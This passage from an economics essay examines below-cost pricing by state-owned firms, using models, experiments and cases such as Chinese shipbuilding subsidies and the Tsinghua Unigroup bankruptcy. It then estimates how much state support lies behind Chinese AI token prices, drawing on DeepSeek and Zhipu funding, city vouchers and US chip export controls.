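The company that wants only revenue loses $1 on every sale. Its price is below cost but not predatory, because it has no rival to drive out and no plan to raise the price later. The company that gives equal weight to revenue and profit charges $4, the same price a pure profit maximiser would charge with a subsidy of $2 per unit. An observer therefore can't tell from the price alone whether a company is giving weight to revenue or receiving a subsidy.

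How far such a company lowers its price also depends on how strongly its customers respond to price. The price elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If the elasticity is the same at every price, the company charges less than marginal cost when it exceeds 1/w. For a company that weights revenue and profit equally, this threshold is 2.

Sappington and Sidak point out that demand is often most elastic where competition is strongest, because customers can switch to another seller. A company that only wants more revenue may therefore cut prices most on the products its rivals sell. An investigator could easily mistake those cuts for an attempt to harm the rivals.

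These results also hold if the company values the number of units sold or maximises revenue while keeping profit above some minimum. They don't hold for every state-owned company. A state-owned company that maximises the combined gains of buyers and producers will usually produce more than a private monopolist, but it won't generally charge less than marginal cost, because a unit sold for less than it costs to make is worth less to its buyer than the resources used to make it. A company that cares mainly about its own customers might charge less than marginal cost, and one that cares about its rival's profits might charge more than a private company would. Private managers who are free to pursue growth at their shareholders' expense could behave like the managers in the model.

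A ban on pricing below marginal cost may not stop a company that wants to be large. It could record some production staff as head office staff, or buy so much equipment that each extra unit costs little to make even though total costs are higher. Sappington and Sidak show that a company has more reason to do both the less it cares about profit. An AI developer that bought far more chips than it needed could comply with the ban while charging little more than the cost of electricity.

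*Competition Law for State-Owned Enterprises*, a companion article by Sappington and Sidak, avoids the term "predatory pricing" because a state-owned company may sell below cost even when it is certain that no rival will leave. They add that its privileges can spare it from having to recoup its losses in the same market. They conclude that the lowest lawful price should typically be higher for state-owned companies than for private ones. Both had been consultants to United Parcel Service, which competes with state postal services and would gain from such a rule. Readers can check the mathematics, but the policy conclusion also depends on how many state companies behave like the one in the model.

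### Are state-owned companies the credible predators?

A threat to sell at a loss deters rivals only if they believe it. *Are Predatory Commitments Credible?* (Lott, 1999) argues that this threat is more credible from government enterprises than from private ones. Shareholders usually reward managers for profit and can dismiss them for losing money, so a private company's threat to fight a long price war is hard to believe. Managers of a public enterprise have no such shareholders, and they gain from its size. A sympathetic review from the Independent Institute, an American think tank, gives the example of a public university that sets tuition far below cost because it needs students to justify the size of its faculty.

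Sappington and Sidak's model supports part of this. A company that wants only revenue would keep its price at $3 whether or not its rivals left, so the rivals have good reason to believe the price will last.

Lott expected private companies that engage in predatory pricing to protect their managers from dismissal and to avoid tying managers' pay to short-term profit. But at companies accused of predation, managers' jobs were no safer than at other companies, and their pay depended more on short-term profit.

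To study state-owned companies, Lott (1995), in *Are government or private enterprises more likely to engage in dumping?*, examined below-cost dumping cases against exporters from non-market economies. He attributed 43% to 94% of the cases opened, and 54% to 100% of the decisions against the exporters, to their public ownership. He tested whether political bias against those countries explained the results and rejected that explanation.

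Sappington and Sidak, in *Are Public Enterprises the Only Credible Predators?*, called the findings on public enterprises "provocative but not definitive". They were less persuaded by the argument about private companies. A private predator can frighten rivals without an unusual pay scheme, by making them think its costs are lower than they are. It also has good reason to avoid paying managers more when profits fall, because a court could treat that as evidence of predation.

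Another weakness of the dumping figures is that dumping need not be predatory. Lott's data would include both predators and exporters that only wanted more revenue, so the figures are better evidence of below-cost pricing than of predation.

*State Ownership in Industrial Policy* (Sluijs, 2025), a review of the field, described research on predatory pricing by state-owned companies as still purely theoretical. Newer models had reproduced Sappington and Sidak's result, but nobody had tested it. *Exclusionary Pricing by State-Owned Enterprises* (Heine and Sluijs, 2026) then tested it in a laboratory, using markets with a dominant company and a smaller entrant. In one version, both companies were private. In another, the dominant company was state-owned and less efficient than the entrant. In the third, it was state-owned and its objective was social welfare.

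Heine and Sluijs found widespread exclusionary pricing followed by a competitor's exit in both the private and the mixed markets. Prices below cost drove competitors out in all three versions. The survivor then charged monopoly prices, which left buyers worse off and reduced the total gains from trade.

The inefficient state-owned company tried to exclude the entrant, but the entrant had lower costs, withstood the low prices and eventually took over the market. The state-owned company that pursued social welfare did drive entrants out. Low prices served its objective, so it had less to lose from setting them, and some of the prices that excluded rivals were above its break-even level. Below-cost exclusion also occurred in this market, although in Sappington and Sidak's theory a welfare maximiser doesn't generally price below marginal cost.

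The private companies also excluded rivals, so these results count against Lott's claim that only public enterprises can credibly do so. The experimenters chose each company's objective, so the results don't show how real state-owned companies behave. They also can't show how a government reacts when losses run into billions, because laboratory stakes are small (Higashida's students took home about ¥3,500 each) and participants don't have to defend a deficit to a finance ministry or close a factory.

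Whether a price war ends in monopoly prices may also depend on the experiment's design. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) found in two experiments that competitors came back after a price war. Buyers used to low prices also refused to accept monopoly prices and used their purchasing power to maintain competition. Large buyers of AI services could do the same by giving some of their work to a second supplier, even at a higher price.

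### A low price that never ends

Suppose a foreign government funds a low price forever. Its company sells AI services abroad for $3 per unit, although each unit costs $4 to produce, and never raises the price to recover its losses. Does this harm the buyers?

On the simplest view, buyers are receiving a gift from foreign taxpayers. If demand is P = 6 − Q and every seller's cost is $4 per unit, competition would bring the price down to $4, and buyers would take two units. At a state-backed price of $3, they take three. Their consumer surplus rises from $2 to $4.50, a gain of $2.50, while the foreign government pays $3 to cover a loss of $1 on each unit. The 50-cent difference is wasted because the third unit costs $4 to produce and is worth less than that to its buyer. Foreign taxpayers bear that waste, so on these figures they have more reason to complain than the buyers do.

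Fink showed in a simple model that consumers lose overall when a state-owned company sells below marginal cost in one market and covers the loss by charging more in another. Suppose a company sells two products, each with a unit cost of $4 and demand of Q = 10 − P. If both sell at cost, total consumer surplus is $36. If the company sells the first for $3, it loses $7 on it and has to charge about $5.59 for the second to break even. Buyers of the first product gain $6.50 and buyers of the second lose about $8.26, so a country whose citizens buy only the first product still gains.

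Even when foreign taxpayers pay for everything, some buyers can lose because rivals close. For example, a hospital might value a local company's more accurate transcription at $3 more per unit than the subsidised service. It would choose the local company at $4 over the subsidised service at $3. But if too few other customers would do the same, the local company can't cover its fixed costs and shuts down. The hospital then saves $1 per unit but loses accuracy worth $3. The rivals that close may also be the more efficient producers. A company with a unit cost of $3.50 can't survive against a price of $3, even though it could do the same work at a lower cost than the subsidised seller.

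Lost innovation could be a larger harm. Suppose competition would have cut costs, and therefore prices, by 20% a year. A $4 price would have fallen to $3.20 after one year and $2.56 after two. If the rivals that would have driven those cuts have left, buyers still paying $3 in the third year are paying more than they would have without the subsidy. Buyers benefit only while the subsidised price stays below what the competitive price would have been, which nobody can observe once the competition has gone.

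But losing some rivals doesn't always reduce innovation. The state-owned company may do research, and cheap AI services may encourage business customers to develop new products. Sluijs cites a model in which a private company benefits freely from a state-owned competitor's research, and total welfare rises. The net effect on innovation depends on whether the subsidised company keeps improving and how many independent developers remain.

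Buyers also have to consider whether the subsidy will last. No government can bind its successors, and one that never wants its money back may still want something else, such as diplomatic support or control over who has access. A country that saves $1 billion a year by using the subsidised service, but would lose $20 billion if the supply stopped suddenly, comes out ahead on average only if the chance of a cut-off is below 5% a year.

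The gift argument holds on price, provided that the subsidised price keeps up with falling costs. Buyers are harmed when they have no other supplier to turn to if the service stops improving or its owner changes the terms, not merely because local companies can't match foreign money. They can reduce that risk and still accept the subsidy. In the last example, if keeping a second supplier in business cost $300 million a year, the country would still save $700 million.

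## How long state-funded losses can last

A company can keep selling below cost only as long as its funder can cover the losses, its funder is willing to cover them, and the company can get the chips, electricity and other inputs it needs to serve its customers. If each of these conditions has a 95% chance of holding in any given year, independently of the others, the chance that all three hold for ten years is about 21%. In practice they are linked, since a government that is short of money is also less willing to subsidise other people's use of AI.

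### The ability to pay

The annual loss is the quantity sold multiplied by the gap between unit cost and price:

L = Q × (c − p)

If the quantity Q grows by a factor g each year and the gap per token changes by a factor h, the loss after n years is the first year's loss multiplied by (g × h)ⁿ. When use triples each year and the gap halves, the loss grows by half each year, because 3 × ½ = 1.5. At that rate, a $1 billion loss grows to about $7.6 billion after five years. The size of later losses depends heavily on how fast the gap closes.

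| Change in the gap each year, while use triples | Annual loss after five years, starting from $1 billion |
|---|---|
| No change | $243 billion |
| Falls by half | $7.6 billion |
| Falls by two thirds | $1 billion |
| Falls by three quarters | $0.24 billion |

Growing use increases the loss only if the price of each token is below the cost of serving it. If the price exceeds that cost but revenue doesn't yet cover training, each extra sale reduces the loss, as it did for the developer with the $100 million model.

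When the gap halves each year, the losses total $20.8 billion over the six years, which is less than private investors put into Uber. It would be a small item for China, where governments spent about 28.5 trillion yuan (roughly $4 trillion) from their general budgets in 2024. Of that spending, $7.6 billion is about 0.2%.

A better comparison is with what China already spends on favoured industries. *Industrial Policy in China* (Garcia-Macia, Kothari and Tao, 2025), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), uses listed companies' financial reports and the land registry to estimate the cost at about 4% of GDP a year, or roughly $700 billion in an economy of about $18 trillion. That includes tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land as well as cash. Cash subsidies were the largest part, at 2% of GDP, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the Center for Freedom and Prosperity's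 *China's Self-Sabotaging Industrial Policy and Lessons for America*.

The IMF economists also estimate that these policies make the economy about 1.2% less productive by drawing labour and capital away from better uses. That would cost China about $200 billion of output a year, a loss that does not appear in any budget.

A loss of $7.6 billion would therefore be about 1% of China's spending on industrial policy. Even China would struggle if the gap didn't narrow, because a loss of $243 billion would be about a third of that spending. If a smaller country with a GDP of $500 billion spent the same 4% of GDP on industrial policy, it would have $20 billion for all its favoured industries, and the $7.6 billion loss would take up 38% of that.

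### What the money bought in shipbuilding

China has already funded one industry on a larger scale than this. Its subsidies to shipyards averaged $11.3 billion a year from 2006 to 2013, according to Barwick, Kalouptsidi and Zahur (2025), in *Industrial Policy Implementation*. There was no public record of the subsidies, so they inferred the amounts from the yards' costs. They estimated the cost of building ships from data on 266 Chinese, 108 Japanese and 46 South Korean yards, and the cost of expanding or opening a yard from data on the Chinese yards. They counted as a subsidy any fall in Chinese costs after the policy began that steel prices and the yards' own characteristics couldn't explain. They then simulated the industry up to 2050 with and without each kind of support.

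| Kind of subsidy | Estimated amount, 2006–2013 | Extra long-run profit for Chinese yards per yuan of this subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Entry, such as cheap coastal land | 431 billion yuan | 0.32 yuan |
| Production, such as cheap steel and export credit | 156 billion yuan | 0.50 yuan |
| Investment, such as low-interest loans | 37 billion yuan | 0.74 yuan |
| All three together | 624 billion yuan ($91 billion) | 0.18 yuan |

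The three kinds of subsidy did worse together than any of them did alone. Cheap land attracted small, high-cost shipyards, and the other subsidies kept them in business.

The policy raised China's share of the world market by 42%, and 70% of the extra output replaced ships that Japanese and South Korean yards would have built. It also lowered world prices. After 2009, bulk carriers cost 16.8% less than they would have without the subsidies. Shipowners gained 290 billion yuan from the lower prices. Most of this was the transfer to foreign buyers described earlier, since Chinese owners placed less than a tenth of the world's orders.

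The yards never recouped the money. So many had opened that none had much power over prices, and Barwick and colleagues found no sign that costs fell with experience. The state may have had goals other than profit. The researchers calculate that the larger fleet cut freight rates by 6% and increased China's trade by about $144 billion a year, and they see some evidence that naval shipbuilding benefited.

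The government paid out about 90% of the shipbuilding subsidies between 2006 and 2008. The financial crisis then pushed ship prices down, and in 2009 the government stopped approving new yards. From 2013 it gave priority to a "White List" of approved companies, which had 60 names in 2014. By 2020 the number of active yards had fallen by almost half from its peak. The state kept supporting the industry even though it had dropped many of the companies. The production and investment subsidies had no official end date, and some were still running when the study appeared.

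### An industry that grew up and an airline that didn't

Losses can also end because the company no longer needs the help. *Why China Succeeds* (2026) gives electric cars and batteries as an example, arguing that the government created a protected first market where companies could earn revenue and learn from customers before they faced full competition. *Chinese Industrial Policy*, from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, counters that China's failures in aircraft and semiconductors greatly outnumber its successes, and questions whether even electric cars are a success. An industry's growth doesn't prove that support worked, because the industry might have grown anyway. The shipbuilding study does try to estimate what would have happened without support.

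Italy supported its national airline, Alitalia, for a long time without making it self-supporting. When the airline went into administration in 2017, the Italian government lent it €900 million. In September 2021 the European Commission ruled that the loans were illegal state aid. Alitalia stopped flying a month later, and a new state-owned company, ITA Airways, took over part of its fleet. Italy still wanted an airline and could afford one, but European Union rules limited how often it could rescue the same company.

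### The default of Tsinghua Unigroup

Lenders cannot assume that China will keep an important technology company out of bankruptcy. Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate linked to Tsinghua University in Beijing, went into bankruptcy restructuring after growing through borrowing. In 2015 it made an unsuccessful $23 billion bid for the American memory maker Micron. Its debt rose from 97.7 billion yuan to 172 billion yuan ($26.5 billion) in the two years to the end of 2019, while its income came in slowly, according to Caixin's *Tsinghua Unigroup’s Bankruptcy Restructuring Sets Back China’s Chip Dreams* (2021).

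In November 2020 Unigroup failed to repay a bond worth 1.3 billion yuan, about $200 million. A default on one bond can put a company in default on others, and the South China Morning Post's *China’s would-be chip darling Tsinghua Unigroup bedevilled by debt and bad bets* counted seven affected bonds worth about $3.6 billion. The central government could easily have paid the first $200 million but didn't, which suggests that the limit on its support was its willingness to pay.

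In July 2021, a Beijing court accepted a creditor's bankruptcy application against Tsinghua Unigroup. A valuation put the company's assets at 121.5 billion yuan and its debts at 137.6 billion yuan. Its chairman claimed that the restructuring plan would cause a loss of $11 billion. The managers replied that even the highest bids had not covered the debts, as Yicai Global's *Tsinghua Unigroup Defends Restructuring Plan* reported.

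The winning consortium, led by two investment firms, paid 60 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *Bankrupt Unigroup Gets $9.4 Billion to Advance Restructuring* (2022). Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Tsinghua Unigroup Completes Bankruptcy Reorganization* (2022) reported that the consortium's holding company owned all of Unigroup by July 2022.

Creditors received $8.94 billion in cash and swapped other debt for shares, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's Tsinghua Unigroup completes debt restructuring*. The newspaper put the debt owed to unsecured creditors alone at 124 billion yuan ($19.5 billion), more than twice the cash paid, so their recovery depended heavily on the shares. A further $2 billion of bonds sold abroad were restructured separately, and the law firm White & Case advised the liquidators on that restructuring.

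The chip businesses kept running throughout. A government that wants the chips can therefore save the operations and leave the lenders with losses. Lenders who expect this treatment will ask for higher interest or refuse to lend, so an AI developer financed by debt might run out of money well before the state gives up on the technology.

### Why governments stop paying

Governments are often slow to stop funding losses. *How state ownership biases government support* (190researchblog) describes a study of German hospitals by Schmidt, Tafti and Mang (2026). In 2009 Germany gave hospitals stimulus money under rules that required equal treatment of public and private owners. Public hospitals that received money still got about €700,000 more than comparable private ones, and the average award was €1.3 million.

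To account for the possibility that public hospitals were simply older or had poorer patients, the researchers predicted each hospital's ownership in 2009 from who owned it when it was founded, often a century or more before. The favouritism was strongest where an election was close, and politicians of the left and right behaved alike. An AI developer has fewer employees and is less visible to voters than a local hospital, so the electoral motive is probably weaker for AI.

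Other demands on the budget make it harder for a state to keep funding losses. Money spent on cheap tokens isn't available for pensions or hospitals, and the choice gets harder when tax revenue falls. In China, parts of the state also compete with each other. *The hidden costs of China's industrial policy*, written by the IMF economists for NewsDay, describes local governments duplicating each other's efforts by subsidising the same national priorities. Stanford SCCEI's *Mapping Two Decades of China's Industrial Policies*, a summary of research by Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu, reports that companies have lower revenue, profits and productivity in cities that copy other cities' policies.

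This kind of competition makes recoupment very unlikely. If five cities each cover one carmaker's losses, all five carmakers stay in the market, and none can raise its price without losing customers to the others. Each city might be glad to stop paying if the others did.

Falling prices across the economy add to the strain because debts don't shrink with them. If a company's debt payments take 10% of its sales revenue, and its prices fall by 20% while it sells the same number of units, the payments take 12.5%. Chinese producer prices fell year on year in every month from 2023 to 2025. Price wars, which had seemed like a way to build an industry, began to look like a threat to suppliers, banks and tax revenue.

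The Chinese government calls ruinous price competition "involution" and is campaigning against it. In 2026 the campaign moved from political signals to rules that regulators can enforce, according to China Policy's *anti-involution enforcement gains legal teeth under competition law*. Regulators are to look at cost structures, quality, production efficiency and market conditions as well as price. A company that is nowhere near a monopoly can still break the rules if its low prices damage the long-term health of its industry.

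Cars are the clearest case. On 11 February 2026 China's competition and consumer regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation, issued guidelines that ban selling cars below cost, according to Mok's summary in *Guidelines for Price Act Compliance in the Automotive Industry* (2026). *China bans below-cost car sales to curb price war* (The Nation Thailand, 2026) explains that cost means total cost, including administration, financing, sales and marketing. If a car costs 100,000 yuan to make in the factory and carries another 20,000 yuan of these expenses, selling it for 110,000 yuan breaks the rule even though the price covers the factory costs. The guidelines also bar carmakers from pressing dealers to sell at a loss in return for rebates.

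A total-cost rule is very strict for an industry with large fixed costs. If sales fall, each car has to cover a larger share of those costs, so the lowest lawful price rises just when the company most needs customers. The same rule would have barred the AI developer with the $100 million model from charging $3, although that price was well above its average variable cost.

China Policy names solar power, batteries and electric vehicles as the priority industries. AI services aren't among them, but some of their prices rose in 2026 anyway. People's Daily Online's *一场席卷产业链的供需博弈* (2026) reported that Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu had raised their cloud computing prices, some by more than 30%. Chen (2026), in *Chinese AI firms shift toward monetization*, describes leading model developers raising prices and introducing new commercial licences to earn a more lasting return on their investment. The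 shift was far from complete, as price cuts that autumn showed.

Despite the campaign, Beijing is "doubling down" on industrial policy, according to Boullenois, Black and Caruso (2026) in *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, a report for the US Chamber of Commerce. They conclude that it is extending support to more layers of production, including services and frontier technologies. The Chamber has an interest in this conclusion because it represents American companies that compete with Chinese ones, but the conclusion is consistent with the campaign. A government can keep paying for factories and research while forbidding the companies it supports to spend the money on a price war. The companies may then survive for decades, but they won't keep their prices low for that long.

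### Chips that money cannot buy

US restrictions on exports of the most advanced chips limit how much Chinese AI developers can lose by selling services below cost. Unlike a carmaker, which can usually buy more steel if it has enough money, these developers have money but can't get all the chips they want.

Suppose a developer's chips can produce 10 trillion tokens a day, its customers already use all of them, and it loses 50 cents on every million tokens, or about $1.8 billion a year. If it cuts the price by another 50 cents, its loss doubles, but it can't serve any more requests, so its rivals keep the customers it has no room for. The Business Times described the same dilemma for Chinese developers in July 2026, because lower prices win users and market share, while higher prices ration scarce computing power and protect margins.

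Moonshot AI ran into this limit that month. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand was close to its capacity, and no cash subsidy that week would have helped. "Our GPUs are feeling it," the company said, as quoted by Shen (2026) in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. Users also found the model noticeably slower than the leading American ones.

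Renting American chips in data centres outside China gave Chinese developers an important way around the export controls. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close it. The rule requires companies to have a licence to supply advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to a company headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast chips calculate. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small number for a company serving a popular model. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

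Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the new rule could delay it until 2027. Another reason for the possible delay is that American developers have become better at preventing distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Slower releases would also lower prices, because a developer with an ageing model has to charge less to keep its customers.

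The limit isn't fixed. A week before the end of November, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says it performs as well as models three or four times as large, and a smaller model generally needs less computing for each token. Moonshot has looked for capacity in Europe, mainly to serve users, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, but the licence requirement applies worldwide. China can also pay for its own chip factories and power stations, but these take years to build. Until they are running, chip supply is likely to restrict Chinese developers more than the state budget does.

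Open weights are another way around this limit, since a host in Europe or the United States can run the model on its own chips. But the Chinese state isn't paying that host's costs, so the host has to charge enough to cover its chips and electricity or find someone else to fund the loss.

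## How much state money lies behind today's AI prices

A low price for a token can come from low costs, state support or a thin margin:

price = cost without support − support per token + margin

Greater efficiency lowers a company's costs, subsidy offsets part of them, and competition reduces its margin, sometimes below zero. Outsiders see only the resulting price. A company that charges 28 cents per million tokens might have costs of 20 cents, no subsidy and a margin of 8 cents, or costs of 35 cents, a subsidy of 10 cents and a margin of 3 cents.

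*Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, compares the prices of two models with the same score on a benchmark index in January 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost an average of $1.20 per million tokens across input and output, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, about four times as much.

Subsidies are unlikely to explain a gap that large across the whole market. By March 2026 China was using 140 trillion tokens a day. A subsidy of $3.61 per million tokens would cost about $184 billion a year, roughly a quarter of what the IMF economists estimate China spends on all its industrial policy. The calculation is crude, because many of those tokens came from cheaper models, and it doesn't rule out heavy support for one company.

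### State money in DeepSeek and Zhipu

DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026. Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, had paid for everything, according to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026). The first round raised about 50 billion yuan, including 20 billion from Liang himself. Shortly before it closed, *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026), an article for the American security site War on the Rocks, described China's national AI fund as leading the talks. The fund ended up contributing 1 billion yuan, or 2%.

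State investors played a much larger part in DeepSeek's second round, in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, as summarised by the Chinese technology site Zhidongxi, reports that the round raised 105.5 billion yuan, 27% of it (about 28.5 billion) from state investors. The national AI fund added another 1 billion, while China Mobile, China Telecom, China Life and two state-backed financial firms put in between 2 and 8 billion each. DeepSeek hasn't confirmed the total, but company registration records are consistent with it. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that China Mobile supplied about 7.7% of the round, which would be 8.1 billion yuan.

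Buying shares is a subsidy only if the state pays more than a private investor would, or accepts worse terms. If the state investors had paid 28.5 billion yuan for shares worth 22.8 billion, the subsidy would be 5.7 billion. There is little sign that they overpaid or accepted worse terms. They invested alongside Tencent and other private companies, and in the first round the national fund got better terms than anyone else. The other outside investors had to put their money into an entity Liang held, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed sooner.

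The money also came too late to explain DeepSeek's best-known low prices. The company had launched V2 and R1, and cut the price of V4-Pro, before any state investor put money in. It raised its prices two months after the first funding round.

State equity could still pay for a future price war, though it buys less computing in China than elsewhere. During the four months of the second round, the price of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million to 19 million yuan, more than five times the price in most other countries. At that price, the state investors' 28.5 billion yuan would buy 1,500 servers, compared with more than 7,500 in most other countries.

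Lin suggests that DeepSeek wanted state-backed investors mainly for access to their computing infrastructure. A discount on rented chips would lower DeepSeek's marginal cost, but Lin gives no evidence of one.

Zhipu (legally Knowledge Atlas Technology) is easier to examine because it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and publishes audited accounts. DIGITIMES links two state-backed Hangzhou investors to a 1 billion yuan funding round in March 2025. It puts Zhipu's total funding by then at over 16 billion yuan, but Webull, citing the prospectus, gives just over 8.3 billion for all eight rounds before the listing. Neither figure separates state money from private money.

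Knowledge Atlas Technology (Zhipu) lost 4.7 billion yuan in 2025, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*. Companies often record government grants as "other income", and Zhipu's other income from all sources was 14.8 million yuan, or 0.3% of the loss. It also held 180 million yuan of deferred income, which often includes grants whose conditions a company hasn't yet met. Zhipu's government grants could exceed these amounts, because accounting rules also allow a company to deduct a grant from the expense it covers.

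Zhipu owed banks about 690 million yuan at the end of 2025 and could borrow another 5.2 billion. If state banks had lent the 690 million at two percentage points below the market rate, the support would be worth about 14 million yuan a year. The unused 5.2 billion would help Zhipu survive a price war, but by March 2026 the company had raised its API prices by 83% from their level at the end of 2025.

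### Support for data centres and customers

Much of the documented support goes to data centres and businesses that buy computing or tokens. *Token成为地方政府招商新筹码* (虎嗅网, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes cities using vouchers to compete for AI companies. *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar scheme in Haizhu, a district of Guangzhou.

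| Who receives it | Support | What is known about payment |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud providers in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia | Up to 50% off electricity bills | Offered, total unknown |
| Buyers of computing in Shanghai | 600 million yuan of vouchers a year | Issued, amount redeemed unknown |
| Buyers of computing in Guiyang | 140 million yuan of vouchers, covering up to 30% of a bill | Issued, amount redeemed unknown |
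| Buyers of computing in Wuhan | 100 million yuan of vouchers | Issued, amount redeemed unknown |
| Companies in Haizhu with a registered model or algorithm | Up to 50% of spending on inference or training optimisation, capped at 1.5 million yuan a year each | Announced in August 2026 |

A voucher lowers what the customer pays but doesn't lower the advertised price. If a model is listed at $1 per million tokens and a city pays half, the customer pays 50 cents, but the advertised price is still $1. Buyers in Europe or America don't get vouchers, so vouchers can't directly explain why Chinese models look cheap to them. Vouchers may even raise advertised prices by increasing demand when chips are short.

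The vouchers in Shanghai, Guiyang and Wuhan total 840 million yuan. Spread over a year of China's token use at the March 2026 rate, they amount to about a quarter of a US cent per million tokens, less than 2% of what DeepSeek then charged for input to V4-Flash. If all 31 of mainland China's provincial-level regions spent as much as Shanghai, the average subsidy would be about 5 cents per million tokens, which would matter for the cheapest models. But vouchers often don't reach the companies that buy tokens. Huxiu reports that many cities give credit for computing that these companies can't use, and that one Wuhan district excludes applicants with both fewer than 20 staff and less than 5 million yuan in revenue.

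Some vouchers go to developers themselves. Provincial vouchers for training cover 20 to 50% of the cloud bill, according to *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026), a paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy centre. Training is a fixed cost, so these vouchers don't make it cheaper to serve one more request.

Cheap electricity lowers marginal cost only modestly. If electricity makes up 15% of the cost of a token, halving the bill cuts that cost by 7.5%. The discounts are also in the wrong places for much of the market. Huxiu explains that western data centres mostly suit training, while services that must respond immediately still depend on computing in the east. Luong notes that data centres in the three discount regions were running at only 20 to 30% of capacity. DeepSeek may benefit later, since it is reportedly building a large data centre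 in Inner Mongolia (Global Times, *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round*, 2026).

Computing centres owned by state companies may provide a larger subsidy. Huxiu reports that these centres receive subsidies only for the use of their computing, and that the subsidies do not cover the depreciation of what they built. For example, if a centre's full cost is 10 yuan per chip-hour and it charges 7, the developer renting the chip receives 3 yuan of support an hour. If the chip produces 10 million tokens in that hour, the support comes to 0.3 yuan, or about 4 US cents, per million tokens. The centre would record this as a loss, but the developer's accounts would show only an ordinary rental bill.

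### How much efficiency explains

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) makes the most detailed case that efficiency explains falling AI prices. It combines the prices of 318 models on one day in March 2026, records of 3,237 models from the research group Epoch AI, and 62 prices from 2020 to 2026. Its headline example is the drop from $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in 2020 to $0.10 for a better Google model in 2025. Du estimates that prices halved every 1.1 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years in the middle of the market. Prices of the most expensive models followed no steady trend.

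To explain why Chinese models cost less to train, Du compares OpenAI's GPT-4.5, at $340 million, with DeepSeek-V3, at $5.4 million. GPT-4.5 cost 63 times as much but needed about 115 times as many calculations. DeepSeek therefore paid nearly twice as much per calculation, whereas subsidised inputs would have made each calculation cheaper. Across a wider set of models, the average cost per calculation was 7% higher in China, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.228). Du concludes that the difference in training costs comes from model architecture. DeepSeek-V3 uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters are used for each token.

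This comparison can't rule out a subsidy. DeepSeek calculated its published training cost, about $5.6 million, by assuming that each chip rented for $2 an hour. The figure would have been the same if a government had paid half the rent. The figure also leaves out earlier research and experiments.

Architecture can't explain the whole difference in computing either. Using 37 billion parameters instead of 671 billion reduces computing by a factor of about 18, leaving a further factor of six to be explained by differences in model size, training data and other choices. Some of the saving may have come from other companies' work. Kotasthane and colleagues point to distillation, which OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers of using on their models.

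Du's productivity index has a similar limitation. It measures how much quality a buyer gets for a given price, so it would count a government-funded price cut as a gain in efficiency. Training costs are only loosely related to token prices. In a sample of 18 models, a 1% higher training cost was associated with a 0.43% higher price, but the link was not significant at the 5% level with more cautious standard errors.

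An outside host sold DeepSeek's V4-Flash for about a third less than DeepSeek itself did, which is better evidence that these models are cheap to serve. If a host can do this profitably without Chinese support, inference needs no subsidy at that price. The host's price is not evidence about the cost of training, because the host did not pay for it.

### Rivalry, and who pays for it

Lin argues that market forces have driven China's rise in AI as much as state direction has. In the price war of May 2024, ByteDance cut the price of one model by 99%. Du's data fit this account, since the price trend changed most sharply in that month. However, Du found that month by searching for the date with the strongest break, which makes the result look more certain than it is. OpenAI's share of the market fell from 65% to 34% over three years.

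Competition explains why a company would accept a thin margin or a loss, but someone has to fund the loss. Lin counts more than 30 provincial governments backing competing AI companies. Suppose three companies would survive without that money and charge 20% above cost, while six survive with it and charge 5% above cost. Competition lowers the price in this example, but state money keeps the extra competitors in business, even though it doesn't directly subsidise any tokens. Any exact split of the price reduction between competition and state money would therefore be arbitrary.

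The main analyses differ on how much the state contributes to low prices. *China's AI competition strategy*, from MERICS, a German research institute on China, attributes them to efficient use of computing and a bid for global market share, and doesn't mention subsidies. Luong also points to Chinese customers' reluctance to pay for software, but adds that Beijing subsidises their access to models. Kotasthane and colleagues give the state the largest role. They argue that controls on moving savings abroad give state banks a vast pool of cheap money, which funds too many competitors, who then drive prices towards zero.

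That last account fits solar panels and electric cars better than it fits AI in 2026. DeepSeek's early funding came from a hedge fund, and both DeepSeek and Zhipu raised prices when chips ran short. Kotasthane and colleagues reply that China has too much computing capacity overall, but it can have idle data centres in its west and still be short of advanced chips. A developer can't serve a popular model on chips that are too slow or too far from its users.

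### The same questions in America, the Gulf and Europe

American support has mostly gone to companies without changing the cost of a token. In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The government had already awarded $5.7 billion of that as grants but had not yet paid it, so adding those grants to the stake would count the same money twice. Intel made few of the chips that ran leading models, so the deal could have little effect on token prices.

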